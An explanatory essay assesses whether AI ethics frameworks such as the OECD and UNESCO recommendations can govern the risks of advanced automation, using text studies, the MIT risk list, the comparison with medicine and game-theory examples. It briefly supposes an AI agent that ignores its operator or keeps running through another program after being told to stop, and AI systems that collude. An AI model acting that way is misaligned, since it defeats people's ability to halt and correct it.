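# Whether Existing Ethics Frameworks Can Govern the Risks of Advanced Automation

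## What ethics frameworks for AI are, and what governing a risk requires

An ethics framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a published set of principles for how people should build and use AI systems, sometimes with guidance on applying them. Governments, companies, professional bodies and campaign groups have issued many such frameworks since about 2016. Few have the force of law. Fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability recur across them. Whether they can reduce the risks of systems that act with little human direction is disputed. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote that there were hundreds of frameworks and found little evidence that they had changed how anyone designs AI. However, the works they cite for that judgement date from 2019 and 2020, and much evidence has appeared since.

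### The main terms

A principle is a short general statement of what AI should respect or achieve. A typical one appears in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states: "AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". The Recommendation is an example of an ethics framework. It contains five principles, five recommendations for national policy and a set of definitions.

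A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make and no penalty enforces. For example, the Finnish software company Tieto published guidelines promising that its AI systems can be explained. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) quotes this promise in its review of 200 documents. A binding rule is a duty set by law or contract, with a penalty or remedy for breach. The leading example is the European Union's AI Act, under which regulators can fine companies. *Responsible AI* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) describes the Act as the world's first comprehensive law on AI.

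Some documents are hard to class as either binding or voluntary. In its public list of frameworks, the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020), the campaign group AlgorithmWatch classed a company's guidelines as binding if an ethics board or ombudsperson could at least question the company's decisions. The power to question a decision is much weaker than a penalty, so such guidelines are better counted as voluntary.

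A risk is a possible harm, judged by how likely and how severe it is. One example is unfair treatment of job applicants, which became an actual harm when a recruitment system at Amazon systematically discriminated against women, according to Jafari and colleagues.

Harm reduction means fewer or less severe harms than there would have been without the measure. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so somebody has to estimate it. Road-safety researchers, for example, estimate how many lives seat belts save by working out how many belted survivors would probably have died unbelted. A raw count of deaths can't show whether seat belts work, because deaths can rise in a year when people drive more. The same problem is acute for AI, because its use is growing so fast that total harm could rise even under a measure that works.

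Advanced automation means AI systems that carry out long or consequential tasks with little human direction. Driverless cars, the most visible case, were making hundreds of thousands of trips a week in the United States by 2025, according to that year's statistics cited by Carroll and colleagues. In offices, Jafari and colleagues reported in January 2026 that automating routine cognitive tasks had raised productivity by 15 to 40 per cent, though that range does not separate work AI does alone from work it does with a person. In late 2026 the term also covers AI agents. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that receives a goal in ordinary words, plans the steps, writes and runs code, operates other software, and may work for hours without a person approving each action. Most well-known frameworks predate such agents.

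### How many frameworks there are, and what they have in common

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), of ETH Zurich, made the first large count in *Artificial Intelligence*. They found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88 per cent of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third of the documents, and no African or South American country had produced one independently of an international body.

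Later counts were higher. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, April 2020) reported that the AlgorithmWatch list had more than 160 entries, only ten of which had practical enforcement mechanisms. The list had reached 173 entries when the group, short of money, stopped accepting submissions in April 2024. Corrêa and colleagues collected 200 documents from 37 countries, 61 of them from 2018, the peak of what they call the AI ethics boom. They classed 98 per cent of the documents as "soft law", meaning guidelines without legal obligation, and found stricter, legally binding proposals in 4.5 per cent (a document could contain both). Only 2 per cent offered practical tools for putting a principle into effect. Fewer than one in five government documents proposed anything binding, so companies' inability to make law does not fully explain the imbalance.

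Each team chose its own languages, search methods and inclusion rules, so the difference between the counts of 84 and 200 does not show growth over a fixed period.

The studies agree fairly well on content. Jobin and colleagues sorted the wording of their 84 documents into eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The least common were sustainability, in 14, and solidarity, in 6.

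The best-known attempt to boil the lists down is by Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*. They took six prominent documents, among them the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 and a report by a committee of the UK House of Lords, and extracted 47 principles. All 47, they argued, fit under five headings. Four come from medical ethics:

- Beneficence: AI should promote the well-being of people and the planet.
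- Non-maleficence: those who build AI should avoid harm, including invasions of privacy, misuse and an arms race.
- Autonomy: people should keep the power to decide which decisions they hand to machines, and be able to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.
- Justice: the benefits of AI should be shared, and its use should not discriminate unfairly.

Floridi and Cowls add a fifth principle, explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. They think it makes the other four usable, because people need some understanding of a system to judge whether it does good or to hold anyone accountable for the harm it does.

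*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, reached similar findings by a different method. It mapped 36 documents and grouped their contents into eight themes. According to Corrêa and colleagues' tally of that study, fairness appeared in every document, privacy and accountability in 97 per cent, and human control of technology in 69 per cent.

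Two frameworks have the backing of many states. The OECD adopted its Recommendation, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, on 22 May 2019, and the G20 drew its own principles from it a month later. Ministers amended the Recommendation on 3 May 2024, when it had 47 adherents including the European Union, according to the OECD (2024). One amendment is especially relevant to advanced automation because it provides for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people safely override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

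The second is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which all 193 member states adopted in November 2021, according to UNESCO. It sets out four values, ten principles and a series of policy areas, the first of which is ethical impact assessment. The principles include proportionality and doing no harm, safety, fairness, sustainability and privacy. States implement the recommendation voluntarily.

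AI ethics frameworks agree more on the names of their principles than on what those principles require. Corrêa and colleagues found one document that explains fairness as AI providing social and economic opportunities for all, and another that explains it as AI not causing unjust harm. A company could satisfy the second while doing nothing about the first. They also compared two definitions of transparency and found that only one included auditing. Floridi and Cowls warn that similar terms often stand for different things in their own synthesis too.

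### A reference list of risks

Principles describe what is desirable, so checking whether they govern risks requires a separate list of what could go wrong, preferably one not derived from the principles. The fullest available list is the AI Risk Repository, which a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) first released in 2024 and published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026.

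For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched for documents that classify AI risks across many sectors and places. They screened 17,288 records with help from machine learning and added expert recommendations until December 2025. They extracted 1,725 entries from the resulting 74 documents, then tried to sort them into an existing classification and revised it until the entries fit. The final version has 24 risks in seven domains.

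| Domain | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
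| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits; greater inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency or interpretability; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

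"Competitive dynamics" refers to developers or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons development, that increase a system's potential for mass harm no matter who directs it. "Multi-agent risks" arise when AI systems interact, because the systems may collude or one failure may set off others.

The list is useful partly because the same word can cover different dangers. "Privacy" may mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or that a government uses AI to watch its citizens, and a safeguard against the leak does nothing about the surveillance. But the list doesn't include estimates of how likely or severe each risk is, a gap that MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* addresses with the ratings of 272 experts. Slattery and colleagues also have not yet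 tested whether outsiders would sort new risks in the same way. And the list mixes harms, such as discrimination, with conditions that make other harms more likely, such as governance failure and competitive dynamics. An ethics framework could be quite good at addressing the harms without being able to change those conditions.

Advanced automation is relevant to nearly every row, since an agent can discriminate or leak data as readily as a simpler program. It is most directly relevant to loss of human agency, AI pursuing its own goals, poor robustness and multi-agent risks, because each of these gets worse when no person checks the intermediate steps.

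### Six steps from a statement to less harm

For a written principle to reduce a risk, six things have to happen. The OECD's provision on overriding AI systems shows what each involves.

1. The statement names the right risk. The OECD's wording on undue harm and undesired behaviour is broad enough to take in an AI agent that ignores its operator.
2. It is specific enough to guide a choice. Someone has to settle who may halt an agent, how quickly and on what signs of trouble. "As appropriate" leaves all of that open.
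3. The people or systems concerned apply it. Engineers build the stop control and the staff on duty use it. If the principle is addressed to an AI model, through its instructions or through a constitution (a written statement of how the model should act and why, used in training it), the model has to apply it too.
4. The organisation keeps to it when it costs something. Halting an agent may mean a missed deadline or an angry customer.
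5. The AI system behaves differently. The agent really does stop, and does not carry on through some other program it has started.
6. Less harm follows than otherwise would have.

Adopting a principle does not complete any step after the second, and acting on it does not show that the last two have been completed. A framework can also seem adequate at every step and still achieve little, because all six must succeed. If each step had an 80% chance of success given success at the ones before (an invented figure), all six would succeed only about 26% of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26).

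Different steps require different kinds of evidence. Researchers can check whether frameworks name the right risks by comparing the texts with a list such as MIT's. They can also examine how specific the wording is, and conceptual arguments help here, such as the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt's argument that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. Neither method can show what people do after reading a framework.

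Experiments can test whether ethical principles change behaviour. A researcher may give a code of ethics to one group and not to another and compare their decisions, or train one AI model on written principles and compare it with a model trained without them. The second kind of experiment measures the AI system's behaviour directly, though in test conditions. Surveys and interviews with practitioners cover ordinary working life but rely on what people report about themselves.

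Whether companies keep to a principle when it costs them money is harder to study, because no experimenter can put a company's revenue at stake. The evidence comes from studies that score companies against their public commitments and from case histories of promises that became expensive. The case histories overrepresent broken promises, because kept ones seldom make the news. There is reason to expect companies to struggle at this step because, as MIT points out, a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage while everyone shares the benefit.

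Only records of harm provide direct evidence about the last step, and they must come with a credible comparison, such as similar places with and without a rule. No such records exist for catastrophes that have never happened, so expert judgement is used instead. It may come from an opt-in canvass, answered by whoever chooses to reply, or from a Delphi study, in which experts see one another's anonymous reasons and may revise their answers. Experts can consider the whole chain at once, but their answers are forecasts rather than observations of any link in it.

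Frameworks may also reduce harm indirectly, by shaping legislation. Corrêa and colleagues cite the argument that principles are an early stage from which stricter rules develop, and the OECD concluded in its 2024 review that its Recommendation had become a significant reference for national policymaking. However, the OECD was judging its own text, and a reference in a policy document does not show that any harm was prevented. Still, a principle that becomes law may reduce harm even if hardly any company acted on it while it was voluntary. The credit would then belong partly to the principle and partly to the law's penalties.

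## Conceptual arguments about whether principles can guide decisions

A principle can reduce harm only if it is specific enough to guide a choice and the people it applies to follow it even when they lose something by doing so. Since about 2019, philosophers and social scientists have disputed whether AI principles can meet either condition. Much of the dispute concerns a comparison with medicine, where doctors have used very similar principles for decades.

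### The comparison with medicine

Four of the five principles in Floridi and Cowls's synthesis go back to *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, first published in 1979. In their approach, called principlism, people specify a principle by adding detail until it fits a kind of case, and they balance it against other principles when the two conflict. Respect for autonomy, for example, becomes the rule that a surgeon needs the patient's informed consent. If a patient refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life, respect for autonomy conflicts with beneficence, and the people responsible have to decide which matters more in her case.

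AI frameworks took over the principles without most of what surrounds them in a hospital. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that AI development lacks four things that medicine has:

- Common aims and duties to the person served. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI development has no equivalent of the patient, and company staff owe their main duty to shareholders.
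- A professional history. Doctors have worked out over centuries what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such account.
- Proven methods of applying principles. Hospitals have ethics committees, codes and precedents. Researchers have devised methods for building values into software, but have tried them mostly in universities.
- Legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose the licence to practise. Most countries require no licence of a software engineer.

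Shared aims give people a starting point for balancing principles. A doctor who is unsure how to weigh two principles can begin from the patient's interests. A firm that sells software for scoring benefit claims serves the agency that pays for it, and the claimants may want something different. Mittelstadt argues that ethical decisions then become a contest between interests. He considers the objection that medicine has such conflicts too, since hospitals have budgets and private firms develop many new treatments, and he answers that strict regulation protects patients from them. That is a fair answer, but it relies on law rather than shared aims. If regulation restrains a profit-making hospital, similar regulation might restrain an AI company. Mittelstadt seems to accept this, because he writes that the principled approach would count as a success if it led to a regulatory framework giving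 developers clear duties towards users.

Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, objects to the comparison between medicine and AI development. Beauchamp and Childress derived their principles from what they call common morality, which applies to everyone everywhere, rather than from the aims of the medical profession. The principles therefore apply to AI developers too. This argument does not address the doubt, raised by the missing duties and sanctions, about whether developers will act on the principles.

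Medicine's professional history is less flattering than the comparison suggests. The American Medical Association's first code, of 1847, took a paternalistic approach to maximising benefit and minimising harm, and respect for the patient's autonomy grew only later. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners. The Belmont Report of 1978, which set out principles for research on human subjects in the United States, followed the Tuskegee study, whose researchers had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Centuries of professional tradition had not prevented these abuses, and the principles in their present form were developed in response to them. A field without such a history can therefore develop one, though people are harmed in the process. That may be tolerable for harms that are limited and come to light early, such as those from a biased hiring tool,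 but it is a poor plan for a harm that could be catastrophic the first time.

Some differences between medicine and AI development would remain however much time developers had. Doctors can often see the effects of their treatment, but developers may never learn how a system affected the people it was used to assess. Mittelstadt adds that large teams build these systems, that perhaps no one understands a whole system, and that problems can rarely be traced to one person's decision. These conditions make it hard for developers to build up a body of judged cases like the one doctors use to specify their principles.

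Doctors rarely refer explicitly to high-level principles when they decide about a patient. They work from hospital policies and precedents that already specify most of what the principles require. AI developers now have many more aids of this sort than in 2019. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) describes a typology by Jessica Morley and colleagues that matches tools to five principles and seven stages of development, but finds that developers do not yet seem to use such tools in their ordinary work. *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) proposes a three-step procedure for military AI, run by an independent ethics board that includes several interested parties. The board chooses how finely to model a system's life cycle before it interprets the principles. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo,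 2024) reports that defence organisations have begun publishing their own guidance. AI still lacks proof that these methods work in commercial development, and *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) finds that frameworks still rarely give operational detail on preparing data, aligning models or monitoring them after release.

*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) repeats a common complaint that principles can conflict and have no agreed order of precedence. Medicine has no agreed ranking either, but hospitals manage because they have people with the authority to settle conflicts and a record of how earlier ones were settled. A procedure like Taddeo and colleagues' is meant to provide the same, and it would probably help more than a ranking.

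Accountability is the part of the comparison with the best empirical support. Whoever balances principles has a lot of discretion. A doctor who uses that discretion badly may have to answer to a court or a medical board, but the two largest computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, can do little more than expel a member, who may then go on working as before. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of research on professional behaviour which found that codes had a discernible effect on unethical conduct only where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. A test of the ACM's own code on software engineers also found little effect. Mittelstadt's statement that AI had no unified regulatory framework is out of date for the European Union, which now has the AI Act. The Act's fines give companies a reason to take its requirements seriously, but they do not give an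 individual engineer the standing of a doctor, who can refuse an improper order by pointing to the licence they could lose.

The title of Mittelstadt's paper, "Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI", states a modest conclusion that hardly anyone in the debate denies. He would keep principles, but he also recommends licensing the developers of high-risk systems, studying real systems case by case, and judging business models as well as the conduct of individual engineers.

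### The charge that principles are useless

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) called AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless, and argued that work on them does harm by taking money and expertise away from better projects.

He called the principles meaningless because their key terms can cover opposite policies. The Montréal Declaration calls on AI developers to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures. This principle does not settle whether AI is acceptable if it helps people communicate and trade but its energy use damages the habitats of other animals. Oil and gas companies promote AI in the name of sustainability. A company can therefore choose its product first and then define "beneficence" to fit it.

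Munn's charge of isolation concerns the setting in which principles are meant to work. Computing degrees teach little ethics, and he describes a technology industry with a record of sexism and racism, where a code about a product is unlikely to change much. Some of his evidence only indirectly supports this conclusion. He cites a survey of more than 200 experienced women in Silicon Valley, 60 per cent of whom reported unwanted sexual advances. That is a serious finding about how companies treat their staff, but it does not show whether their engineers would ignore a principle about, say, data security.

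Munn calls principles toothless because nothing happens to a company that breaks them. One of his examples is the outside council Google announced in 2019 to review its projects against its AI principles. The council would have had no power to stop a project. He also argues that such arrangements help companies delay legislation.

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, had reached a similar conclusion after comparing 21 guidelines. His short answer to whether they affect decisions in AI development was "No, most often not". He argued that ethics has only weak sanctions, such as loss of reputation or of membership in a professional body, while companies decide by profit and speed. He cited the sociologist Ulrich Beck's comparison of ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aeroplane. He also argued that rivalry between companies and between states makes the problem worse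 because each side comes to see precautions as impediments.

Hagendorff's explanation relies more on social theory than on observation. He holds that business follows its own logic and that ethical arguments from outside can influence it only slightly. Google's withdrawal from a military project after its employees protested is a counterexample. He allows that ethical motives played a part but adds that fear for the company's reputation may also explain it. This is plausible, but if a company's good behaviour can always be explained as self-interest, it can never count as evidence against the view that profit decides what companies do. The motive also matters less than it may seem for reducing harm, since the company drops the dangerous project either way.

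### What defenders say in reply

Lundgren's *In defense of ethical guidelines* (2023) accuses Munn of picking bad examples. Lundgren argues that a guideline must state its requirements clearly enough for someone without training in ethics to tell whether an engineer has met them, but need not explain how to build the product. Lundgren's main example is a set of guidelines from a European research project that turns seven general principles into more than 70 requirements. Under one of these, developers must balance how well a system performs against how well people can understand it. The guidelines add that accuracy may matter more in healthcare, while the ability to explain a decision is much more important in policing.

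This shows that a guideline can offer much more than slogans. But Lundgren is one of the four people who wrote those guidelines, and Corrêa and colleagues' review showed that few frameworks offer anything so practical. Some of the requirements are still vague. Developers must balance the two goals "appropriately", and managers must establish a culture that strongly promotes ethical behaviour. A company with a bad culture will not acquire a good one just because a document requires it, and Lundgren concedes that such requirements are not a complete solution.

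Lundgren replies that a lack of penalties is not the guideline's fault, because other institutions can supply them. His example is the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets European standards, often without an outside check. The example shows that self-certification can work under a binding rule, since the law requires the mark for the products it covers and authorities can order a product off the market if the declaration is false. A company that only announces its principles is under no such rule unless, as Lundgren also suggests, it makes the announcement legally binding on itself.

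Ratti defends principles on more philosophical grounds by distinguishing them from rules. A rule settles the cases it applies to, whereas principles have to be weighed against one another, so it is a mistake to complain that they don't provide enough information to follow. They resemble the articles of a national constitution, which give a general direction and leave communities to work out standards for particular cases. On this view, critics such as Munn expect principles to function as rules. The defence is right about how principlism is supposed to operate, but it relies heavily on communities to work out the standards. Medicine has such communities, but Mittelstadt doubted that AI development does.

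Munn's conclusion is also stronger than his premises support. If principles fail on their own, they need help, but they may still contribute something. To reach the stronger conclusion, Munn relies on the claim that resources are zero-sum, so that effort spent on principles is taken from better work, but he gives no figures for how much principles cost or where the money would otherwise go. One of the better approaches he recommends is to test facial analysis systems on sets of faces balanced by gender and skin colour. Somebody has to think that equal accuracy across skin colours matters before running that test, and "AI should be fair" is a reasonable first statement of why.

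Even a vague principle can rule some options out, particularly if it includes a prohibition. The expert group that wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission considered including prohibitions, as unalterable principles or red lines. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that industry representatives got them deleted. Companies would have had little reason to object if such statements could never affect them. But the episode is also evidence against the hope that consensus will produce strong principles, since the negotiators gave up the firm wording.

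Published principles also give critics a standard to hold a company to. In Computer Weekly's *AI experts question tech industry's ethical commitments*, the sociologist Alex Hanna discusses Google employees who opposed the company's AI contracts with the Israeli government. Google's principles had not stopped it from taking the contracts, but the employees could use the principles to organise because they were public. In the same article, Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, admired the employees but argued that people should not have to risk their careers to get a company to behave ethically, because protecting the public is the job of legislators.

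The last defence of principles is that they prepare the way for law. Lundgren cites an IEEE discussion document on ethical design that became the starting point for several technical standards, which can in turn support regulation. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* traces the EU's AI Act partly to earlier work on principles such as fairness and accountability. Hagendorff and Munn claim almost the reverse, that companies publish principles to persuade legislators that no law is necessary. Both views could be right about different periods. Voluntary principles did not prevent the EU from passing a law, but nobody knows whether it would have done so sooner without them.

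### What "be fair" leaves open

Hagendorff noticed that the values most common in guidelines, such as fairness and privacy, are the ones for which engineers have or could develop technical solutions. Munn found it stunning that anyone could treat such contested questions as nearly solved. Technical work can settle only part of these questions, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a company uses software to screen job applicants. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants. In group A, 60 are suitable for the job, and in group B, 30 are. In both groups, the software passes 80 per cent of the suitable applicants and 20 per cent of the unsuitable ones.

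| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants selected | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 8 of 40 | 14 of 70 |
| Total selected | 56 | 38 |
| Share of those selected who are suitable | 86% | 63% |

The screen is fair in one sense, because suitable people have the same chance of rejection whichever group they belong to, and the same is true of unsuitable people. But its precision, the share of selected people who are suitable, is 86 per cent for group A and only 63 per cent for group B. A manager who noticed this might distrust candidates from group B, including suitable ones. The screen also selects 56 people from one group and 38 from the other, which some would consider unfair in itself.

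The gap in precision does not come from a programming mistake. Among the people selected, the ratio of suitable to unsuitable equals the ratio among all applicants multiplied by the ratio of the two pass rates:

selected suitable / selected unsuitable = (suitable / unsuitable) × (80% / 20%)

Among those who pass, group A has (60/40) × 4 = 6 suitable people for every unsuitable one, and group B has (30/70) × 4, or about 1.7. If the pass rates are the same in both groups and some unsuitable people pass, precision can be equal only if both groups have the same proportion of suitable applicants.

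The company could equalise precision by treating the groups differently. To reach 86 per cent in group B while still selecting 24 suitable applicants, it could select only 4 of the 70 unsuitable ones, or about 6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in group A. An unsuitable applicant from group A would then be three and a half times as likely to be selected as one from group B.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved the general result, often called the impossibility theorem of fairness, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, first released in 2016. The paper considers three conditions for scores that estimate how likely each person is to have some trait: a given score means the same probability in both groups, people with the trait get the same average score in both groups, and people without the trait do too. No scoring system can meet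 all three unless it predicts perfectly or the trait is equally common in the two groups. The dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, was largely of this kind. The news organisation ProPublica compared error rates between Black and white defendants and found the program biased, while the company that sold it defended it on the basis of precision. Ratti describes the two sides as disagreeing over which notion of fairness was right.

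So "be fair" does not settle the design. Lundgren uses the same theorem against Munn. He argues that if nobody can satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once, a general principle can name the value at stake, and the guideline can then require developers to choose a measure and make their choice public. This seems right, but while publication lets outsiders check the result, it does not justify the choice. As Mittelstadt points out, agreeing on a principle does not mean agreeing on the rules that people derive from it, and each step needs its own argument. The rejected applicants may have agreed that hiring should be fair without agreeing to the company's measure.

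Even so, the principle of fairness can still rule out some screens. A second screen might treat group A as before but pass only 40 per cent of the suitable applicants in group B, along with 20 per cent of the unsuitable ones. It would select 26 people from B, of whom 12, or 46 per cent, would be suitable. The gaps between the groups in error rates, precision and number selected would all be wider than under the first screen. Someone who asked only for fairness, without saying which kind, would have grounds to reject it.

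The calculation also depends on measuring suitability correctly. Ratti discusses an American health algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. The algorithm used healthcare spending to estimate how ill patients were, but people with poor access to care spend less however ill they are. As a result, it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, even though it appeared to be well calibrated across races. A company could satisfy any of the formal measures and still be unfair if its data on suitability have a similar fault.

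Fairness can also conflict with other values. In *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, Petersen (2021) asks what decision-makers should do when non-discrimination, accuracy, privacy and transparency clash, using computer-assisted sentencing as an example. A court may have to gather more personal data to find out whether a program discriminates, and defendants then lose some privacy.

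Principles are harder to apply when software acts with little supervision. A doctor can balance them with the patient in the room, but when an AI agent sorts applications overnight, either someone has to decide beforehand how to balance them or the model has to do it. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined the written instructions that software developers give to coding agents and sorted them by Australia's official AI ethics principles. The categories overlapped. For example, an instruction to report failures instead of hiding them could count under reliability or transparency. This makes classification harder for researchers, but an agent can follow the instruction without knowing which principle it serves. Developers can also constrain an agent through its settings, for example by blocking a destructive command. Such a block requires no interpretation, but it protects only against dangers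 that someone foresaw. For other dangers, people still have to rely on general principles and the judgement of the person or system applying them.

### When caution costs money

Even a perfectly clear principle can fail if people gain by breaking it. Suppose two companies are developing similar AI systems, and each can be careful or rush. If both are careful, each gets 3 units of success. If both rush, each gets 1, because accidents and a damaged reputation reduce the gains. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. Let *c* be any additional loss to a company from rushing, whether through conscience, penalties or lost trust. The table gives the payoff to one company.

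| | The other is careful | The other rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 0 |
| Rush | 4 − *c* | 1 − *c* |

When *c* is zero, each company gets 1 more by rushing than by being careful, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is more than 1, each company does better by being careful, whatever the other does, so both are careful and neither bears the cost.

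If *c*, the penalty or guilt a company incurs by rushing, is between 0 and 1, both companies still rush. When *c* is 0.5, they end up with 0.5 each, so it has only made them worse off. A strong conscience on one side isn't enough either. If *c* is 1.5 for one company and zero for the other, the first is careful and gets nothing while the second rushes and gets 4. If only the more scrupulous companies take a framework seriously, they may lose the market to the others.

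Critics and defenders of ethics frameworks can both accept this arithmetic but differ on how large *c* is and what could raise it. Hagendorff thinks the penalties available to enforce ethics do not seriously threaten a company. Hanna told Computer Weekly that bad publicity is the only incentive and that it rarely affects the share price. Mittelstadt observes that fear for one's reputation works only while the public is paying attention, and that a developer can gain trust at once by signing a code, without giving anything up. A framework might then even lower *c*, if its good name protects a company that rushes. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) records a similar warning from several scholars that companies may offer an ethics statement instead of real accountability.

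Defenders think that *c* can grow. Employees may refuse to work on a project that contradicts the company's published principles. Professional habits may change, as they did in medicine, until cutting a safety test seems shameful and not just risky. According to Lundgren, guidelines can also become standards or legally binding promises, which carry penalties. Most of these mechanisms need something besides the text of a principle, such as organised staff, a professional culture or a court. Some critics would agree, and Mittelstadt's own recommendations would raise *c* by similar means.

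The game also leaves out repeated encounters, in which companies can punish each other for rushing. Suppose a company that rushes once provokes its rival into rushing from then on. It gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so being careful is the better choice if, after each round, the chance of another is greater than one in three. This threat of punishment works only if each company can see what the other is doing, which would make openness about safety testing more valuable than most other principles. It also fails if a single lead could end the contest for good, as some people expect of the most advanced AI.

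The payoffs may be wrong. If a company that rushed while its rival was careful got 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid unreliable systems, each company would prefer to be careful as long as it trusted the other to do the same. A shared framework could then help without any penalty, by giving each company reason to trust the other. Hagendorff holds that an AI race has long been under way in practice, but adds that even the story of a race alone makes precautions less likely. This version of the game supports the second claim, since a company that wrongly believes its rival is rushing will rush too.

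Finally, both *c* and the gain from rushing vary from case to case. A company might well follow a published principle and spend another week on testing when the delay would do it little harm and an embarrassing failure would do more. It is much less likely to follow the same principle, even with the same fear of embarrassment, when the delay could mean losing its largest market.

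## What studies of the texts show about the risks covered

The downsides of caution matter only where a framework asks for caution. Researchers find out which risks the frameworks and related documents mention by reading many of them and counting what they contain.

### How a text study works

Researchers choose a set of documents, called a corpus. They code it by following written instructions to label each statement or document, for example as "privacy" or "no risk mentioned". They count the labels, and two or more people label some of the same passages separately to check whether they agree.

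Raw agreement can mislead. Suppose two coders read 100 statements and each labels 10 of them "safety". They agree on 7 of these and both leave another 87 unlabelled, so they agree on 94 statements in all. But two people who each labelled a random 10 per cent would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), mostly on the blanks. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

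κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.67

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Language models now do much of the labelling of texts, and their results can depend heavily on how researchers instruct them. *Ethics by Configuration*, the study of developers' instructions to coding agents, used two models to find statements matching Australia's AI ethics principles. The models found an estimated 35 per cent of the relevant files when the prompt only defined the principles, and about 90 per cent after the researchers added examples of borderline cases. The researchers could estimate these shares only because people had labelled more than a thousand files by hand. Two of the labellers worked independently on 93 files, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.81.

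A model can also misapply a category. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how a language model classified more than 950 governance documents by the 24 risks in MIT's list. "Governance failure" was one of the most covered risks, but the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map* warns readers not to rely on that result because the model did not apply the category accurately enough. A document that sets up an oversight board is easy to confuse with one that discusses how oversight might fail.

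A careful text study can show which risks documents discuss and which they omit, but not what organizations do in practice. *Unmitigated* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose it without doing much about it. An omission also doesn't prove that a risk is ungoverned. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which coded 684 federal documents about AI, notes that general laws, mostly excluded from its corpus, may cover some of the gaps.

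### Measures and tools for applying the principles

An organisation needs measures to check whether it is following a principle. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 such measures from 257 computing papers, using the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in ethics guidelines. For each measure, they recorded the principle, the part of the AI system it examined, and the hazard and harm it concerned. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a lending model making more errors about one group. The harm is what someone then suffers, such as losing a loan.

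About 90 per cent of the measures concerned four principles: fairness (46.4 per cent), transparency (21.1), privacy (14.2) and trust (10.6), with some measures counted under more than one. The other seven principles had 79 measures between them. These seven include non-maleficence and responsibility, both of which Jobin and colleagues had found in most guidelines. A principle can therefore be common in frameworks even though researchers have published few ways to check whether anyone follows it.

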